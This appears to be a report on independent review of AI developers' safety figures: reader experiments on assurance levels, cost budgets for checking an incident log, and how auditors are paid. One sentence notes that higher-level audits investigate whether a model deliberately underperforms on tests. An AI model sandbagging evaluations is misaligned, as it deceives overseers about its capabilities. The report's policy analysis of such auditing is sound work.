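### Does a description of the work help?

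There is less evidence for describing the work. Quick and Yalçin cite a 2020 experiment in which readers were most confident when a report combined reasonable assurance with a description of procedures that the reviewer had written for that engagement. This suggests that readers respond to specific descriptions.

Readers can become more confident in a review without understanding it better. A good description should raise their confidence in thorough work and lower it in superficial work. But if a reviewer describes three days of interviews in impressive detail, readers may trust the result more because of the detail. To test this, researchers would have to give some participants a detailed description of weak work and see whether their confidence fell.

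Readers may also ignore technical details or not know what to do with them. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) studied whether professional investors use the materiality threshold that an auditor applied to a company's accounts. They found no consistent evidence that investors did, either in their main experiment with 246 investors or in two smaller ones with 91 more. The investors' understanding of materiality also differed from what regulators assert.

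A reviewer of AI safety figures could explain the consequence of a threshold instead of only giving its size. Readers would probably find "We would have asked the developer to correct an error of three or more incidents" easier to use than "we set materiality at 6%". But none of these experiments tested that wording, and the reviewer would have to add that some smaller errors, such as leaving out a theft of model weights, could also be material.

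### Can limited assurance look worse than none?

In a French experiment that Sheldon and Jenkins cite, 108 financial analysts considered a company's environmental disclosures. They were less likely to recommend the company if its disclosures came with a low level of assurance than if the disclosures came with none.

If this result were typical, a developer could be better off publishing its incident figures without a review than paying for limited assurance. The other evidence mostly points the opposite way:

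- The Turkish analysts' average trust was 3.52 with no assurance and 4.74 with limited assurance. Their likelihood of buying shares also rose, from 2.78 to 4.48.
- For a company with good emissions figures, Sheldon and Jenkins's participants found the report more believable with limited assurance than with none (p = 0.010). Reasonable assurance produced no significant gain over none.
- For a company with poor emissions figures, believability was lower with limited assurance than with none, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.168).

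Sheldon and Jenkins found a benefit only from limited assurance, though Quick and Yalçin describe their study as finding one only from reasonable assurance. The actual result is the more surprising of the two. Their explanation is that participants with no assurance report had assumed somebody had checked the figures. A reasonable assurance report would then only have confirmed what they already believed.

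The same assumption could explain the French result. Analysts who saw no assurance may not have thought about assurance, while the words "limited assurance" may have reminded the others that the company could have bought more. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* offers a parallel from outside accounting. In three public health experiments with 6,489 participants in total, it compared labels for the quality of scientific evidence with no label. People reacted more strongly to a low-quality label than to a high-quality one, which made no significant difference compared with no label.

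The subject probably matters too. Corruption is relatively common in Turkey, and the fictitious company was in construction, so analysts may have had little trust in its unreviewed claims, in which case limited assurance could only help. Readers who already distrust AI developers may respond like the Turkish analysts, while readers who assume a well-known developer's figures are right may respond more like the French ones.

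A developer that obtains limited assurance risks looking worse than a competitor that bought no review. It can reduce that risk by explaining what the alternatives were. For example, "We obtained limited assurance on these figures, which was the first outside check of them" gives readers a fairer comparison than the label alone. Regulators could also require every developer to state its level of assurance, including "none", so that developers without a review no longer benefit from saying nothing.

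### Do readers treat a list of findings as an endorsement?

None of these experiments tested an agreed-upon procedures report, so it is still unknown whether readers understand "not an assurance engagement". The closest wording tested was the opinion on procedures in the 2003 study, but an agreed-upon procedures report contains no opinion.

The evidence is indirect, but if most people think that figures without a reviewer's report are verified, many will probably think the same of figures that come with a list of findings and an accounting firm's name. Press coverage of Mazars' report on Binance is an example, although Mazars' own wording encouraged this reading.

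Readers may also take a check of the figures as a favourable judgement of the company. Sheldon and Jenkins asked how attractive the drinks company was as an investment, again on a scale from −3 to +3. When its emissions were much worse than average, the mean rating was −1.41 with no assurance, −0.27 with limited assurance and −0.57 with reasonable assurance. Both improvements were statistically significant, although assurance did not make the report more believable.

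The accountant had given assurance only on the figures, which showed poor performance. Participants might reasonably have thought that a company willing to have bad figures checked was honest or well managed. Bhaskar and colleagues found weaker evidence of a similar effect. MBA students in their study gave managers somewhat more credit if the managers had chosen reasonable assurance (p = 0.060).

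A clean conclusion on a poor incident record could still improve an AI developer's reputation for safety. An agreed-upon procedures report could do the same, even if it lists several exceptions, when readers see only that an outside firm did some checking. People who read only the press release won't see a disclaimer inside that report, so the developer should also say in the release that the reviewer gave no conclusion.

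An AI company or a regulator could test how readers interpret the wording fairly cheaply. It could show the same incident figures to several hundred people who buy software for businesses, with each person randomly assigned to see them with no review, a list of findings or limited assurance. It should ask them whether the reviewer had concluded that the figures were right and had looked for missing incidents, and whether the developer's models were safe, because questions about trust alone would not reveal a misunderstanding.

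### How far the results apply to AI safety reports

The participants were students, auditors, financial analysts and small investors. A government agency choosing a supplier may read an AI safety report more closely than they would, while a journalist may have only an hour to read it. Both will have opinions about AI that people may not have about a fictitious drinks company's emissions, and such opinions can affect what readers believe. When a report had no assurance, Sheldon and Jenkins's participants found bad news significantly more believable than good news (p = 0.014), so a developer with an excellent record may gain more from a review than one that admits to problems.

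The reviewer may also come from outside accounting. Hodge and colleagues found that, with reasonable assurance, participants had more confidence in a report signed by a top accounting firm than in one signed by a specialist consultant. With limited assurance, the type of reviewer made no difference. The study did not cover AI evaluators, who may be better known to readers of safety reports than any accountant. Its result still suggests that readers' confidence in the same wording can depend on who signs it.

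The sizes of these effects are therefore a poor guide to how large they would be for AI safety reports. The same misunderstandings seem likely to occur, though, because they arise from unfamiliar terms and missing information rather than from anything specific to emissions or bribery. AI safety reports may even be harder to understand, since their users have less experience with reviews of such information and AI researchers use "limited assurance" in another sense.

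A reviewer can address the commonest misunderstandings in a short explanation next to its formal conclusion. The contrast between the levels has the most experimental support, and the evidence that readers assume too much checking supports a plain statement of what nobody reviewed. The case for a specific description of the work rests more on common sense. For the 48 incidents, the explanation could be:

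> We give limited assurance on this safety report's statement that the developer closed 45 of its 48 serious incidents within 30 days. We compared 30 closing dates with engineering tickets, searched one week of alerts for missing incidents, and reread 10 incidents that staff had classed as minor. Reasonable assurance, the level given by an audit of financial statements, would have required substantially more work and given us a better chance of finding a material error. We noticed nothing to suggest that the statement is materially wrong, but we are not giving an opinion that it is right or that the developer's models are safe. We did not review any other part of the report.

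## What the engagements cost

Little public information exists about the price of reviewing an AI safety report. A developer planning a budget can start from one rough estimate for AI audits and some official estimates for emissions assurance, but otherwise has to guess how many days the work will take.

### Published estimates

Brundage and colleagues give cost estimates for their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) "with very high uncertainty". An audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more. They expect the two highest levels to cost several million dollars a year.

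A good part of that money would probably pay for testing models. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and probes the system's limits. At AAL-2, it also repeats some of the company's tests and investigates whether the model deliberately underperforms on them. A review of non-capability safety information needs no such testing and resembles the organisational part of these audits, in which the auditor reads release checklists and decision records and interviews staff. The estimates do not give separate costs for the two kinds of work.

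The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives cost estimates for work closer to a review of incident statistics. In it, the US securities regulator proposes to withdraw climate rules that it adopted in 2024 and that never took effect. The rules would have required larger listed companies to obtain assurance on their greenhouse gas emissions if those emissions were material. The SEC estimates that limited assurance would cost each company $56,916 a year, based on its 2024 estimate adjusted for inflation.

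Its totals also imply a price for reasonable assurance. Under the rules, the largest companies would have moved from limited to reasonable assurance after a four-year transition, while the next tier stayed at limited assurance, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. By the tenth year, the SEC estimates annual compliance costs of $960,919 for a company in the top tier and $855,549 for one in the next. If the two tiers differ only in their level of assurance, reasonable assurance costs:

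$56,916 + ($960,919 − $855,549) = $162,286

This is about 2.9 times the price of limited assurance.

| Work | Estimated price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit | $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement | Loose estimate, January 2026, including model tests |
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more per engagement | As above |
| Limited assurance on emissions | About $57,000 a year | Official 2024 estimate, adjusted for inflation |
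| Reasonable assurance on emissions | About $162,000 a year | Calculated from the official totals |

The emissions figures are estimates too. The regulator drew on surveys, fees for related services and figures from companies, some of them anonymous, and the companies' own estimates varied widely. The regulator was arguing in 2026 that the rules cost too much, but it probably did not inflate the figures to support that argument, because it took them from its 2024 release adopting the rules. Companies have established methods for measuring emissions, whereas a developer has to write its own incident criteria, which the reviewer may need longer to assess.

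Agreed-upon procedures have no typical price because the parties choose the work each time. IFAC presents this flexibility as one of the service's main benefits, since a client can limit the engagement to a single item.

### A budget for the 48 incidents

The following budget is for a review of the developer's statement that it closed 45 of 48 serious incidents within 30 days. Its figures for days of work are all assumptions, as is the single rate of $3,000 a day for everyone on the review.

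| Task (assumed days) | Agreed-upon procedures | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the terms and any procedures | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Learn how the developer handles incidents, and plan | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Test the controls over the log | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Trace closing dates to engineering tickets | 2 (15 dates) | 4 (30 dates) | 6 (45 dates) |
| Search alerts for unlogged incidents | 0 | 5 (one week of alerts) | 20 (four weeks of alerts) |
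| Reread incidents that staff classed as minor | 0 | 2 (10 incidents) | 8 (40 incidents) |
| Get help from a security expert | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Draft and check the report | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total days** | **8** | **25** | **63** |
| **Fee at an assumed $3,000 a day** | **$24,000** | **$75,000** | **$189,000** |

In this budget, reasonable assurance costs about 2.5 times as much as limited assurance. The ratio for emissions is similar, but this is not evidence that the budget is right, because different assumptions would have produced a different ratio. At the same daily rate, the estimate for AAL-1 would pay for 100 to 200 days of work.

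Checking closing dates in 30 records instead of 15 adds two days and $6,000 to this budget. As calculated earlier, it reduces the chance of missing all three wrong dates from about 32% to 5%. Searching for unlogged incidents costs much more, at $15,000 for each week of alerts. A developer trying to save money will therefore be tempted to cut the search first, although it is the only task in the budget that could reveal a serious incident missing from the developer's records.

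### What raises or lowers the price

Some of the work takes about as long for five incidents as for 48. Under limited assurance, agreeing the terms, planning and reporting take 11 of the 25 days. A small developer therefore pays more per incident. The SEC likewise notes that compliance costs do not necessarily fall in proportion to a company's size. A developer can spread these fixed costs by asking for a conclusion on several figures at once. Figures from the same system are the cheapest to add. For instance, the number of incidents and the average closing time both come from the log, whereas a count of safety staff requires payroll records and new interviews.

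A reviewer that already knows the company can also save time. IFAC gives the example of a company whose management reports quarterly on its targets. At the end of each year, the shareholders appoint one reviewer under two engagement letters, one for the financial audit and one for agreed-upon procedures. An AI developer could ask its financial auditor for a similar arrangement, but that auditor would probably have to hire more security experts than an AI evaluation group would.

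Using an expert also adds work for the reviewer. IFAC explains that even for agreed-upon procedures, the reviewer has to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of the expert's work, and stay involved enough to take responsibility for the findings. Three days of an expert's time could therefore require an additional day of the reviewer's.

Secure access slows the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers use monitored company devices or work on the company's premises. They also describe "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. If such precautions lengthened limited assurance on the incident log by 20% (another assumption), they would add five days, or $15,000. The developer could reduce the added time and cost by preparing a secure copy of the relevant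 tickets before the reviewer arrives, provided the reviewer can check the copy against the live system.

Drafting costs depend largely on the developer. If it changes its definition of a serious incident after the reviewer has finished testing, the reviewer may have to reclassify incidents and recalculate the rate. A fixed fee could cover one round of comments on the draft, with further rounds charged by the day.

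Reviewers may also charge more if someone could sue them over a wrong conclusion. Companies and other commenters on the American climate rules warned that litigation risk could raise audit fees and insurance premiums. The 2024 rules would have limited one kind of liability for assurance providers, and the SEC acknowledges that without this limit, companies may find assurance harder to obtain. A contract between a developer and its reviewer can cap the reviewer's liability to the developer, but the cap may not bind a customer who relied on the report.

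Qualified reviewers may be scarce. Commenters on the climate rules expected a shortage of assurance providers to push up fees. In 2024, the regulator thought supply would eventually catch up with demand. AI companies could face the same problem sooner, because the companies in the White House accord must all hire an external auditor by the same date.

### Are agreed-upon procedures always the cheapest?

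The smallest possible engagement will usually use agreed-upon procedures, because a developer can ask a reviewer to compare only 15 dates. A reviewer giving limited assurance has to do enough work to obtain meaningful assurance, however little the developer wants to spend. IFAC notes that smaller companies exempt from a compulsory audit may choose agreed-upon procedures on particular items, such as stock or unpaid invoices, instead of a full audit.

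Agreed-upon procedures cost less mainly because they involve less work. Suppose the developer asks for procedures that match the limited assurance work, covering 30 dates, one week of alerts and 10 minor incidents. The tests and the expert would still take 14 days. The parties might need five days to agree on the procedures, because they would have to write an objective rule for which alerts count as serious. With one day to understand the purpose and three to report, the total would be 23 days and $69,000, only $6,000 less than limited assurance.

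A longer list of procedures could easily cost more than limited assurance. Tracing all 45 dates and searching four weeks of alerts would take 26 days. Adding six days to agree on the procedures, one to understand the purpose, three for the expert and five to report gives 41 days and $123,000. The developer would pay 64% more than for limited assurance and get more evidence but no conclusion. Limited assurance on how many times the board's safety committee met, however, might take only six days and cost $18,000, less than the basic agreed-upon procedures in the table.

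Agreed-upon procedures are easier to price in advance than limited assurance. When the reviewer finds that staff closed incident 19 after 41 days instead of 28, it reports the exception and continues with the list. Under limited assurance, the reviewer must investigate further if it sees a sign of a possible material error. It might trace the other 15 dates (two days), search another week of alerts (five days) and discuss the results with the developer (one day). This would add $24,000, or about a third, to the fee. A developer that buys assurance should budget for extra work, because a fixed fee that doesn't allow for it would give the reviewer a reason to investigate less.

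### Costs beyond the fee

The developer's staff have to find records, explain systems and answer questions. If they spend half as many days as the reviewer, the three engagements in the table would take about 4, 12 and 31 days of staff time. Some of that time would come from security engineers who might otherwise be fixing the incidents under review.

Preparing reliable figures can cost as much as checking them. The SEC's estimates for its climate rules allow a rough comparison, because smaller companies would have had to follow many of the rules but not report emissions or obtain assurance on them. The SEC puts their annual compliance costs at $732,687, which is $122,862 less than for companies in the middle tier. Limited assurance accounts for $56,916 of that difference, leaving about $66,000 a year for measuring and reporting emissions. An AI developer with a well-kept incident log has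 already paid most of the equivalent cost. A developer without one should spend money on the log first, because otherwise it would pay a reviewer to find that its records are incomplete.

The review can also delay publication. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports took between three and ten weeks. If a safety report has to appear with a new model, even a week's delay could cost a large developer more in lost sales than the review itself costs. Incident figures for the half-year to 30 June rarely need to appear on a particular day, so the developer could publish them at once, mark them as unreviewed, and add the reviewer's report later.

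Each reporting period requires a new fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment of slower-moving matters, including governance and incident response, perhaps once or twice a year. With two reviews a year, limited assurance on the incident log would cost $150,000, less any saving from the reviewer's familiarity with the system. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make AI audits cheaper over time, but add that spending on computing power for more thorough audits could cancel out the saving.

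Incident tickets may describe security flaws that the developer has not yet fixed, and a reviewer with several clients could accidentally reveal one developer's secrets to another. Contracts can make the reviewer pay for a leak, but money would not undo the theft of a model's weights. The risk depends more on what the reviewer sees than on the form of its report. Under either agreed-upon procedures or limited assurance, a reviewer could compare the tickets' closing dates without reading a technical description of each flaw, but it would need to read much more to judge whether staff had wrongly classed an incident as minor.

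The largest cost may come from an unfavourable result. Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance of receiving a qualified conclusion and losing a contract worth $2 million in profit as a result. The expected loss is $200,000, more than the fee for reasonable assurance in the table. The SEC says that having to disclose voluntary assurance in official filings could also deter some companies from buying it, because the disclosure could expose them to lawsuits.

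But part of this loss would come from the error rather than the review. A customer might discover the unlogged incidents anyway, perhaps after being harmed by one, and would then have reason to doubt the rest of the safety report. The developer can also reduce the risk by hiring a different firm to look for problems privately beforehand, which would add another fee but give the developer time to correct its figures.

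### Who pays the reviewer?

The reviewed company usually pays, for sensible reasons. The company created the need for the review and can include the cost in its prices, so neither taxpayers nor donors have to pay. It can also hire a reviewer immediately, and the contract that sets the fee can cover access and confidentiality. Financial audit has long worked this way.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that many AI evaluators are too small to be independent of the companies that pay them. It cites research showing that financial dependence on clients biased auditors' findings in management's favour. It also cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Because those fees were for consulting, the example supports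 banning auditors from selling other services to a client at least as strongly as it supports changing who pays for the audit.

Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, the hope of being hired again next year may weaken a reviewer's independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of the reviewer's income. Under a 15% limit, a reviewer would need an annual income of at least $500,000 to accept the $75,000 engagement on the incident log, and at least $4 million to accept a $600,000 AAL-1 audit. There are few frontier AI companies, so a specialist reviewer could struggle to stay below the limit with each of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and they want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

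Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the reviewers and pay them. A single $10 million contribution would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits at the estimated prices, or more than 130 limited assurance engagements like the one in the budget, so the contributions are probably large enough. It would be harder to stop the companies from influencing the fund, since they could threaten to leave it and each would still control access to its own records.

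Donors can also pay for reviews, which allows a nonprofit evaluator to work without charging the company. Koivula and Tlaie credit philanthropy with filling the funding gap so far but consider it too unpredictable and too small to support regular reviews. A donor-funded reviewer also still depends on the company for access, and METR has acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with AI companies.

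A government could instead charge the companies and do the checking itself. The European Commission charged the largest online platforms €58.2 million in supervisory fees in 2024 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*). The fees fund its supervision under the Digital Services Act, and the platforms pay for their annual audits separately. Several platforms have challenged the fees in court, so a compulsory levy on AI developers could also take years to settle.

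Until an alternative exists, a developer can reduce the threat that its payments pose to the reviewer's independence. It could hire the reviewer for three years, with no right to cancel because of an unfavourable report, and pay each year's fee before the work begins. The reviewer could publish the fee, any other income from the developer, and the share of its total income they make up. Readers would then know whether the reviewer would lose 2% of its income or half of it if the developer left.
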